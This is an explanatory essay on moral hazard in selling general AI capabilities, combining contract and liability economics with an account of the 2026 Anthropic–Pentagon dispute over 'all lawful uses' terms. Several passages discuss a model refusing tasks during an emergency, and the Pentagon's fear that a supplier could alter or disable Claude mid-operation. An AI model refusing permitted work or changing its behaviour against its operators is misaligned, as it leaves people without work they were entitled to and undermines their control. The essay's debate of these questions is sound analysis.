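# Moral hazard when an AI provider sells a general capability that buyers may use for ends it considers catastrophic or illegitimate

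## What is the moral hazard in selling a general AI capability?

A government agency has too many documents, so it buys access to a large language model, a computer program that can read, write and analyse text. Staff use it to summarise contracts, compare drafts of regulations and find the relevant page in a long file. The same model could also search a population's tax returns, travel records and private messages and list everyone who fits some description. For that, the agency would need more data and different instructions, but it would not need to buy another product.

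The provider is the company that trains the model and sells access to it, and the buyer is the organisation that acquires the model and decides how to use it. The model has a general capability, meaning that it can do many unrelated tasks, so the sale does not determine its use. A firm that sells payroll software has a fair idea of what its customers will do with it, but an AI provider often has very little. The provider may believe that a few of the possible uses would be catastrophic or could never be legitimate. The buyer, often a government, may want an unrestricted-use term, a clause that allows every lawful use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) had a dispute over such a clause in early 2026.

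Part of the difficulty in selling a general AI capability is what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk once a deal is in place, when someone else bears part of the loss and cannot fully observe the risk-taker's conduct.

### Use policies and delivery

A provider sets out its limits in a use policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses that its contracts make binding. A use on the forbidden list is forbidden even if it is legal. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six of the policies prohibited disinformation, but only seven named surveillance and only seven named weapons. Klyman adds that developers alone decide what goes on the list and rarely reveal how they enforce it.

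Two of the largest providers are more explicit about surveillance than that count suggests. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports extensive terms against surveillance and criminal-justice uses at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits one of the agency's two jobs, summarising contracts, and also permits legal research by a police force. It forbids the other job, tracking people without their consent through their communications, movements or associations, even "through analysis of previously collected data". Anthropic keeps the right to tailor these restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate, so the public policy may not be the one that applies to the buyers who matter most here.

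How effective a use policy is depends heavily on how the buyer gets access to the model. When buyers use a public interface, such as a website or a connection for their own software, the model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can inspect requests and suspend customers. Buyers who use a private cloud go through a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which adds another contract. Klyman found it unclear how far those contracts change the original restrictions.

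A closed government network is even more remote, because the model runs on machines that outsiders cannot reach and is sometimes built into a contractor's product. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes US Central Command using Claude within Maven, a platform from the defence contractor Palantir, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.

The provider can also hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever holds them can run and retrain the model without the provider. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), open release of the weights is the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because it defeats most of the obstacles a provider could put up. Giving the weights to a single buyer limits who has access, but the provider still cannot see what those people do with the model.

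A provider that cannot see into the network where its model runs must rely on the buyer's promise and whatever refusals it trained into the model beforehand. This makes usage policies a weak safeguard. When OpenAI announced its 2026 agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified systems, it wrote that other labs had relied mainly on such policies in national security work. OpenAI competes with those labs, so its description should be treated with some caution.

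### Moral hazard in economics

Insurers coined the term "moral hazard." Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traces it to nineteenth-century fire insurance, where it meant bad character combined with temptation. Insurers dealt with it by turning away people they thought wicked and by writing policies that would not tempt the rest.

Economists later stopped treating moral hazard as a matter of character and described the temptation as an incentive. In a 1963 article on medical care, Kenneth Arrow wrote that the insured event should be outside the insured person's control, but that in real life it never completely is. Carelessness makes a fire more likely, and a patient's bill depends on the illness, the choice of doctor and the patient's willingness to use medical services.

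Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that when insured patients seek more care, this is a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, Penn LDI's short history of the exchange, quotes the line. The cost of one patient's extra visits spreads across everyone who buys the same insurance, so no single patient has a reason to hold back.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) covers the part of moral hazard that matters most for AI, which is what each side can see. One party, the agent, privately chooses an action *a*. That action and a random factor *θ* determine an outcome, *x* = *x*(*a*, *θ*). The other party, the principal, sees *x* but not *a*. A contract can therefore reward or punish only results, and a bad result may be due to carelessness or bad luck. If the principal could see *a*, a contract that penalised the wrong action would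 solve the problem.

Holmstrom analyzes the case of a repairman whose unseen effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. With one set of numbers, the best contract gets the owner half the effort he would get if he could watch the repairman. Holmstrom also shows that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off, which is the basic economic argument for monitoring.

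Moral hazard therefore requires a deal, later conduct that the other side cannot fully observe, and harm that falls at least partly on someone other than the person who chooses. The agency's purchase has all three. The later conduct is whatever staff ask the model to do next month, and the harm falls on the people in the records. In effect, those people insure the agency against its own mistakes, though they never agreed to do so and receive no premium. The provider often observes less than Holmstrom's principal, who at least sees the outcome. A provider whose model helped to compile a secret watch list may never learn that the list existed.

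Moral hazard is easy to confuse with three related ideas. One is adverse selection, which concerns what one side already knows when it signs. *Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) classifies moral hazard under hidden actions, within the larger family of games in which one player knows something that another does not. If an agency already plans to sift the population's records when it buys the model, the problem is adverse selection, but if it signs in good faith and drifts into sifting them after a terrorist attack, the problem is moral hazard. Vetting customers helps with the first problem but does little about the second.

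An externality is a cost that falls on outsiders, and it can be fully visible, as chimney smoke is. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) distinguish moral hazard by whether conduct can be observed. In their account, markets can still work efficiently when people influence the events they insure against, provided that others can see what precautions they take. Some writers on AI use "moral hazard" more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governance bodies most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues call this kind of gap "a form of moral hazard". It is a real incentive problem, but it doesn't depend on a deal or on hidden conduct, so "externality" is probably the better word.

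Finally, dual use is a property of a product that can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A dual-use chemical creates no moral hazard if its buyers are under constant inspection and pay for any damage they cause.

### Three hazards under one name

The hazard that providers complain about is that buyers may misuse the capability at the expense of third parties. An unrestricted-use term increases this hazard because what the buyer may do then changes with the law and the government's interpretation of it. *Pentagon Vs Anthropic* (Hari, 2026), a blog essay, describes "all lawful purposes" as a phrase that shifts future moral risk onto the supplier. A blog essay from April 2026 argues that the Pentagon wants to keep its options open because threats and doctrine change quickly, but that those open options become a moral hazard if the provider believes some uses are catastrophic or irredeemably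 illegitimate.

This is one commentator's formulation, with no special authority, and it reaches its conclusion a little too quickly. A buyer that wants to keep its options open has not yet acted on them, and it harms nobody if it never does. The hazard arises only if the buyer can later use an option unseen and others bear the harm. A government buyer can also point out that courts, inspectors general and legislators see some of what it does even where the provider cannot.

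Providers also have a moral hazard, though they mention it less. A provider can take the revenue from a sale while its use policy puts the blame for any harm on the customer. Anthropic, for example, makes users responsible for ensuring that the AI agents they build (programs that carry out tasks on their own) comply with its policy. This rule is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the provider. An unenforced prohibition costs a provider almost nothing and lets it cite the rule if harm occurs. Strict enforcement costs money and, as Klyman notes, can block beneficial uses. The provider's conduct is the hidden part, because outsiders cannot see how hard it looks for violations. The European Union's AI Act does not help much because, by Klyman's account, it requires providers to disclose their use policies but not to enforce them. Not every provider behaves this way, and one that gives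 up a large contract to keep a restriction is clearly accepting a loss of revenue to do so.

Buyers have a different complaint, that the provider indulges its scruples and leaves them to bear the consequences. If a model refuses a task during an emergency, the agency and the people it protects bear the loss, while the provider keeps its reputation and a clean conscience. Hari, who mostly sides with restrictions, fairly describes the Pentagon's view that a supplier with the right to refuse can fail at the worst time.

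This complaint fits the economic definition because a provider also acts after the deal in ways its customer cannot fully observe. Klyman distinguishes the use policy, which governs users, from the rules for the model's own behaviour, which developers impose through training and output filters. A buyer cannot easily inspect that training. Anthropic also states that it will update its use policy as the technology and the risks evolve, so a customer on the standard terms may later be subject to different rules from those in force when it signed.

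A single contract can contain all three hazards, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, letting the provider monitor the agency's requests and cut off its access would reduce misuse, but it would also give the provider much more power to impose its scruples.

### Catastrophic uses and illegitimate ones

Providers object to some uses because of the harm they would cause, and to others because they consider them illegitimate in themselves. A catastrophic use is one that would cause very great harm. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Because such harm can be quantified, a provider could in principle accept the risk if the probability were low enough or the benefit large enough.

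An illegitimate use is one that someone holds to be wrong in itself, or to lack rightful authority, even if it is lawful. If it is irredeemably illegitimate, no fee or safeguard makes it acceptable, regardless of how much damage it does. A secret dossier on one judge, for example, might cause little loss of money or life and still be irredeemably illegitimate. OpenAI's *Principles for national security partnerships* exclude mass domestic surveillance, listing it among the uses that the company "will not support".

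Hari reports that Anthropic raised two objections in its dispute with the Pentagon: today's models make too many mistakes to run weapons without human control, and mass domestic surveillance breaches basic rights. Better models would weaken the reliability objection but not the one about rights, which might become more urgent because a more capable model makes a better surveillance tool.

The line between catastrophic and illegitimate uses is not perfectly clear. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts put "authoritarian lock-in" in the same top category as a million deaths, though they concede that the entries at each level might not be equivalent. Hidden conduct blurs the line further. A provider can say that it would never take part in mass surveillance at any price, but once it sells a general capability to a buyer it cannot watch, there is some chance that it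 will. Unless it sells to no such buyer, it has to decide how much of that risk to accept, even if it prohibits the use absolutely.

### Where the insurance notion fits badly

An insurer and a homeowner agree that a burnt house is a loss, even if they argue about who was careless and who should pay. An AI provider and a government buyer can disagree about whether an outcome is a loss at all. If an agency uses the model to search a population's records and finds a terrorist cell, it will say that the model did what the agency bought it to do, while the provider may count the same search as the harm it feared.

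Of the textbook cases, health insurance comes closest to this, although everyone agrees that illness is bad. Grignon, Hurley and colleagues show in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* that economists have argued since the 1960s about how to judge the extra care that insured patients use. Pauly considered it wasteful, while John Nyman argued from the late 1990s that it was beneficial, since people buy insurance so that they can spend more on care when they fall ill.

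*Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) argues that shifting costs onto others always requires a justification, but that a good one sometimes exists. On this view, calling something a moral hazard does not settle whether it is wrong. If poor parents let their children play school sports only when the children have medical insurance, for example, insurance leads to more risk-taking. But if all children have a right to take part in sports, justice may require accepting that extra risk. A defence ministry could similarly argue that citizens have a claim to its protection, and that providing it brings some additional risk. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the particular use and on who bears the risk.

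Baker's criticisms of the economic model also apply here with some force. The model assumes that money fully compensates for a loss, but it cannot do so for mass death or lost political freedom. The model also assumes that the individual controls the behaviour that produces the loss, but a government buyer consists of thousands of officials and contractors. Baker's larger complaint is that people have used the phrase "moral hazard" to make a contested judgement look like a technical finding, usually to the disadvantage of the sick and injured. Either party to an AI contract can do the same by treating its own list of losses as the agreed one.

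The disagreement also limits how much monitoring can help. In Holmstrom's model, the moral hazard disappears once the principal can see the agent's action. Better monitoring should help in much the same way if the provider and buyer have agreed on a list of forbidden uses. Without that agreement, they would still disagree about whether any use was a loss, even with a complete log of everything the buyer did with the model.

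## When does a buyer cross a limit, and when does a provider set one?

Suppose, for now, that the agency and its provider agree on which outcomes are losses. The hazard then depends on what each stands to gain, as a small model with made-up numbers can illustrate.

Ordinary use of the AI is worth 10 to the agency over the life of the contract (in, say, millions of dollars). The forbidden use, sifting the whole population's records, adds 4 but carries a 0.1 chance of harm of 100 to third parties, for an expected harm of 10. Counting everyone, the forbidden use loses 6 on average. But the agency collects the 4, and if it pays nothing when harm occurs, it will go ahead.

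### What deters a buyer

The provider can threaten to end the contract if it detects the forbidden use, which it does with probability *q*. If the agency would then lose ordinary use, which is worth 10 to it, its expected loss is 10*q*. It holds back only when this loss is greater than 4, so *q* must exceed 0.4, and a provider that catches one violation in three will not deter it.

The threshold depends heavily on when the provider detects the forbidden use. If the provider catches the agency before it has gained anything from that use, the agency loses the 4 as well. It then compares (1 − *q*) × 14 with 10, so *q* only has to exceed about 0.29. If half the contract has already run, the agency has only 5 left to lose, and *q* must exceed 0.8. If a rival supplier could replace 7 of the 10, the agency would lose only 3 even if detection were certain. That is less than the 4 it gains, so no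 amount of monitoring would be enough.

Suppose instead that the agency faces no threat of termination but must pay for any harm it causes. A buyer that could pay the full 100 would expect to pay 10, so it would avoid the forbidden use. But if the agency has assets of only 30, it cannot lose more than that, and its expected liability is 0.1 × 30 = 3. This is less than the 4 it would gain, so it goes ahead. Such a buyer is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause, so liability does not deter it.

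Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the standard analysis. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, and so takes up risky activities too often and takes too little care in them. Liability can still deter a buyer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. With assets above 40, the agency's expected liability exceeds 4 and it holds back, even though its victims could have gone largely uncompensated. Weak sanctions can also deter in combination. An agency that expects to pay 3 in damages and also risks its contract holds back once 3 + 10*q* exceeds 4, which requires a detection rate *q* just above 0.1.

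Shavell shows that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose that a precaution costing 2, such as having a second official check every match, halves the chance of harm and so reduces expected harm by 5. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the agency's expected liability only from 3 to 1.5, so the agency skips it. Under negligence, the precaution removes the whole expected liability of 3, so the agency pays for it. But the agency still searches the records, now without legal risk, and the remaining expected harm of 5 is more than the 4 it gains. Negligence law therefore makes the buyer more careful but doesn't stop the search unless a court treats the search itself as the careless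 act.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a similar result for organisations that deploy AI systems. As the fraction of the social cost that a deployer bears falls towards zero, so does its effort to verify what its systems do. The agency with assets of 30 bears a fraction of 0.3, and it would hold back only if it bore more than 0.4.

A national government can be judgment-proof even though it has plenty of money, because the result depends on what the injurer stands to pay, and the law often shields governments from suit. If victims can recover only 30 from a ministry with a budget of billions, its expected liability is still 3. Secrecy lowers it further, since people who never learn of a search cannot sue over it. Officials do, however, face elections and inspectors general, and they can go to prison. Shavell lists criminal sanctions among the remedies for injurers whom damages do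 not deter.

Compulsory insurance seems to solve the problem. The agency would probably not buy full cover voluntarily, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. If the law makes it buy cover, a fair premium for the forbidden use is 10, which is more than the use is worth to the agency.

This works only if the insurer can see what the agency does. An insurer that cannot distinguish the forbidden use from ordinary use has to charge the same premium for both, so the agency no longer risks even its own 30. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, repeats this warning and adds that such requirements may keep parties with few assets out of activities they should be free to pursue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which analyzes frontier AI, points out that the problem is typically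 worse when the policy covers harm to others, because people who might get hurt themselves have some reason to be careful whatever the policy pays.

### What makes a provider restrict

Suppose the provider can sell access for 5 on unrestricted terms, or for 3 on restricted terms if it can enforce them. The gap of 2 is half of what the forbidden use is worth to the agency, roughly what one would expect if the two bargain as equals. Let *s* be the share of the expected harm of 10 that the provider bears, through lawsuits or lost customers, or simply cares about. The provider gets 5 − 10*s* from selling without limits and 3 from selling with enforceable limits, so it restricts use once *s* exceeds 0.2.

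The share *s* lumps together liability, reputation and conscience, so a provider with heavy liability and no scruples behaves like one with strong scruples and no liability. The three possible contracts look like this for a buyer that pays nothing for the harm and faces no real risk of detection unless the restriction is enforceable:

| Contract | Price | Forbidden use happens? | Provider's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
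|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 5 | Yes | 5 − 10*s* | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| Restricted, enforceable | 3 | No | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Restricted, unenforceable | 3 | Yes | 3 − 10*s* | 14 − 3 = 11 |

An unenforceable restriction lowers the price by 2 without preventing any use. The agency likes this contract best because it pays the lower price and can still use the capability however it wants. A buyer that intends to break a restriction therefore has good reason to sign it without objecting. A buyer that argues openly for an unrestricted-use term is at least offering to pay the higher price.

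The provider's own moral hazard is that it may write unenforceable restrictions anyway, because a clause that puts the blame on the customer can lower *s*. With *s* at 0.5, selling without limits earns the provider 0. If the restriction cuts *s* to 0.2, the provider earns 1, while the people in the records are as badly off as before.

Another, more respectable reason for the restriction is that it may deter other buyers, even though it does not stop this one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the open release of model weights with safeguards that a sophisticated user can remove. Such safeguards can still deter opportunistic users, and they are worth having if the benefit of this deterrence outweighs the friction they add to defensive work and the benefits that users forgo. In the agency example, a buyer that gains only 0.5 from the forbidden use holds back once *q* exceeds 0.05.

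The threshold of 0.2 for *s* assumes the two prices are fixed. If the parties can negotiate, the agency will pay up to 4 extra for unrestricted terms, and a provider with *s* at 0.3 will accept anything above 3. They will make a deal, and the people in the records, who have no part in the negotiation, will bear the risk. The harm matters more to the provider than unrestricted terms are worth to the agency only when *s* exceeds 0.4.

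If the provider considers the forbidden use absolutely illegitimate, it will not sell unrestricted terms at any price. An agency that only wants value for money will then take the restricted contract at 3 and gain 7. But if the agency also holds, as a principle, that no supplier may rule out a lawful use, it will refuse restricted terms however low the price. They then make no deal and lose ordinary use worth 10, to which neither objected. If the provider cannot detect violations, it should not sell to this agency even on restricted terms, because it knows the agency will violate them.

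### Uses that nobody can list

So far the contract has forbidden one use, which both sides understood. Real contracts run for years and are what economists call incomplete, meaning they leave some future situations unaddressed. The provider does not know what next year's model will be able to do. The agency cannot foresee every emergency it will face, and it may be unable to disclose its existing plans. Even when both sides can foresee a use, they may disagree about whether the contract's wording covers it. For example, it is unclear whether searching a million travel records for one suspect counts as mass surveillance.

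Someone has to decide about uses the contract does not settle. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, analysed this power as residual control rights, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) brings the idea into the economics of data. The provider keeps the residual right if it can amend the use policy, while an unrestricted-use term gives that right to the buyer, within the law.

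The buyer fears what economists call hold-up, in which one side exploits the other's dependence after the other has invested in the deal. Suppose the agency must spend 5 to connect the model to its databases and train its staff, and loses this money if it changes supplier. At a price of 3, the project leaves it with 10 − 3 − 5 = 2. But once it has spent the 5, it would rather pay anything up to 10 than lose access. If the provider then raises the price to 6, the agency pays and ends up 1 worse off than if it had never started. An agency that expects this won't start, and the two of them lose a project worth 5.

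The provider can demand something other than money. The provider can also narrow its use policy, replace the model with a version that refuses more tasks, or withdraw the service. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls the danger "supplier boundary control" and argues that such decisions by a vendor can change what a military can decide in practice.

One response is to make the buyer's rights permanent. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the US government was developing procurement rules that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. That would prevent hold-up, because the provider could no longer threaten to withdraw those rights.

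An open licence would also make the provider's position considerably worse, because the provider would be selling uses that do not exist yet at today's price. A provider with *s* at 0.1 accepts unrestricted terms because 5 − 1 = 4 is better than 3. A year later, a new source of data makes possible a use with an expected harm of 60. The provider's share of that harm is 6, which is more than the entire price, and it has no right to reopen the contract. A change in the law can have the same effect.

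The usual advice from the theory is to give the residual right to the side whose investment matters more, since whoever lacks it will invest less. That's hard to apply here, because a buyer without control will build fewer systems on the model, while a provider without control has less reason to develop special versions for government work. The theory is also about the two parties' joint gain, and an arrangement that maximises it could still be terrible for the people in the records.

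Some contract terms reduce one side's fear without adding much to the other's. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* notes that guidance on public purchasing increasingly stresses version control, the right to return to an earlier version, and evaluation before a new version goes live. These terms protect the buyer from sudden changes without permitting any new use.

### If the buyer is right about the benefit

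The forbidden use has been a net loss to society so far only because of the numbers we assumed, which a defence ministry would reject. If we keep those numbers but add a public benefit of 20, because the search sometimes finds a terrorist cell in time, the use is worth 4 + 20 − 10 = 14 to society.

The provider still restricts once *s* exceeds 0.2, because it bears part of the harm and receives none of the benefit. With *s* at 0.3, it gains 1 by refusing, while society forgoes 14, so on this premise the provider is the one whose choice leaves others worse off. If it cared about the same share of the public benefit, it would weigh a benefit of 6 from the search against a harm of 3, and would have no reason to restrict.

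Liability can also deter officials from running a search that would benefit the public on balance. If they count only their agency's gain of 4 but are liable for the full expected harm of 10, they will not run it. This is probably the best argument for the legal shields that made the government judgment-proof in the earlier example.

The threat of termination stops working against an agency that takes the public benefit seriously. The agency expects a gain of 24 from crossing the limit, so losing a contract worth 10 would not deter it even if detection were certain. Termination therefore deters only buyers with weak reasons to cross, and strong conviction is not a reliable sign that a buyer is right.

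The search breaks even for society at a public benefit of 6, but the buyer and the provider each have only part of the evidence about whether it does. The buyer knows what its searches have found, though it may have to keep this secret. The provider probably knows more about how often the model makes mistakes. If those mistakes raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected harm becomes 30, and the search is again a net loss even with the benefit of 20. The buyer also has an interest in estimating a large benefit, and the provider in estimating a large risk. These estimates make no difference to a provider that considers the search illegitimate whatever it finds.

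### Making the provider pay

If a buyer can't pay for all the harm it causes, the law could make the provider liable for the rest. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, analysed such liability for dangerous products, with guns as their main example. In their model, the manufacturer's investment in product safety and the consumer's precautions both lower the probability of injury to a third party.

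Hay and Spier find that consumers alone should be liable when they can pay damages in full. Consumers then take proper care, demand safe products because they expect to pay for accidents, and buy the right quantity. When consumers have limited assets, the best strict liability rule makes them pay what they can and the manufacturer pay the rest.

Under that rule, the agency is liable for 30 and the provider for 70, or 3 and 7 in expected terms. The provider's share *s* becomes 0.7, well above the 0.2 at which it restricts. If it can't enforce a restriction, it still has a reason to build a model that is harder to misuse and to charge a price that reflects the danger. But after the sale, the agency still sifts the records if it can, because its expected liability of 3 is less than its gain of 4. Hay and Spier accept as unavoidable that the consumer takes too little precaution, however much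 the manufacturer pays.

The rule can also backfire when buyers differ. In one of their examples, a product costs $10 to make, and 99 per cent of buyers cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1 per cent cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If manufacturers are not liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If they are liable, the average harm of $3 raises the price to $13, and the harmless buyers leave. Only the harmful buyers remain, and the price rises to $310. An AI provider that had to charge every customer for the harm caused by a few could lose its harmless customers in the same way. The danger is smaller for large government contracts, because the example requires that the seller cannot tell buyers apart, and a provider can tell a defence ministry from its other customers.

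Several of Hay and Spier's other assumptions fit AI imperfectly. They assume perfect competition, no legal costs, and buyers who can see how safe a product is when they buy it. They also assume that the manufacturer cannot control use after the sale, which is fairly accurate for a model on a closed government network but not for one that the provider runs on its own computers. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns AI agents, proposes that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. By that standard, the provider's responsibility should grow with its access, though the principle does not follow from the paper's formal model.

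Hay and Spier's analysis covers deliberate harm as well as accidents, but they leave open whether society should count a criminal's gain as a benefit. The same question arises about the agency's gain of 4. The answer doesn't matter with the original numbers, because the forbidden use is a net loss either way. In a closer case, the buyer would count the gain, but a provider that thinks the use illegitimate would not.

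### Rules that bind only the buyer

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating the uses of a general AI model, but not the model itself, can reduce safety. In the paper's economic model, a provider first brings a technology to some level of safety, and a specialist firm then adapts it and may raise that level further. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its own contribution, and the two share revenue that increases with the final level of safety.

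When the cost and revenue parameters are 1 and revenue is split equally, an unregulated provider contributes 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the provider, to reach 0.49, the provider can stop investing because the specialist will make up the difference to comply. The final level falls to 0.49, the provider's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs and shared revenue, some weak standard just below the unregulated level always has this effect.

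Standards for both firms can work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and both payoffs rise to 0.25. The firms would like to promise each other these investments, but without regulation the specialist would cut its contribution once the provider has invested.

In this model, safety brings in revenue for everyone, and the specialist at worst invests too little in it. An agency that sifts records gains from the harmful act itself, so the result does not carry over directly to it. The backfiring effect is therefore more relevant to careless buyers than to determined ones. For instance, a duty on agencies to test for errors might lead providers to do less testing of their own.

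Whether a minimum standard backfires may also depend on the details of the model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider that sells to several competing firms and finds that a minimum standard for the firms either changes nothing or raises total safety investment, although a very strict one may lead them to give up the technology. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple quadratic costs and its failure to model competition and bargaining directly. The provider may still invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of its safety work to the firms. Neither model settles the matter for catastrophic misuse. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

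Tsoy also finds that if a regulator merely moves some existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety stays the same and the provider's fees go up. Tsoy's assumptions explain the apparent conflict with Hay and Spier, for whom the provider's liability matters a great deal. The firms in Tsoy's model can pay for their accidents, and when the provider shares the liability, the two sides negotiate the firm's safety investment together with the fee. Where the provider cannot observe the buyer's conduct, shifting liability could do real harm. An agency able to pay the full 100 expects to pay 10 and leaves the records alone. If the law moved 70 of the 100 to the provider, the agency would expect to pay only 3 and would start to sift the records.

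## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term?

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term in February 2026, President Donald Trump barred it from all federal work, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The provider in the invented example loses only one sale by refusing an unrestricted-use term. Two federal courts have since ruled on parts of the government's response and reached opposite results.

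The most detailed account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She decided the case without a trial, on mostly undisputed facts.

### From agreement to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

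The use policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that attack without a human decision). Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated these restrictions as a security risk before the dispute.

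In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

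By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December, during these talks, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time and get its permission for any exception to one of its limits. Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions, while Judge Lin treated it as an offer to relax the policy. Both descriptions are fair, because allowing exceptions by phone is more flexible than a flat ban, but a commander in the middle of an operation would still need the supplier's approval.

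On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. One of its headings was "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum probably made compromise harder, because any concession to Anthropic would now be an exception to the department's rule.

The two sides also clashed over an actual operation. The press reported in February that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The court record does not name the operation, but Michael stated in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the technology was used when talking to a software vendor that supports military operations.

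Judge Lin noted that nothing in the record shows whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. She also found that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the ban, that Anthropic did not object to this use. Still, in the Pentagon's view, a supplier that questions one operation might obstruct a later one. If the press reports are accurate, the episode also fits the observation problem described earlier, because Anthropic was asking a third company how a customer had used Claude.

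By this time the argument was public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

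Judge Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. They do contradict each other if the Pentagon feared sabotage. If it feared that a supplier could veto lawful operations, both threats make some sense, because the Pentagon could end the veto by removing the supplier or overriding its refusal.

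Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

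The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access to Anthropic's products almost at once. The Treasury followed on the next working day.

A supply chain risk designation requires formal findings, which the Pentagon produced after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed a determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Hegseth acted under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first enacted in 2010 to protect the military's most sensitive computer systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

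The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and extended the prohibition to defence contracts. Judge Lin dates this order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's report based on the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

In the memorandum, Michael argued that a supplier whose terms restrict the military more than the law does "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". As evidence of hostility, he cited the company's statements to the press, the proposed approval role and the question about the operation.

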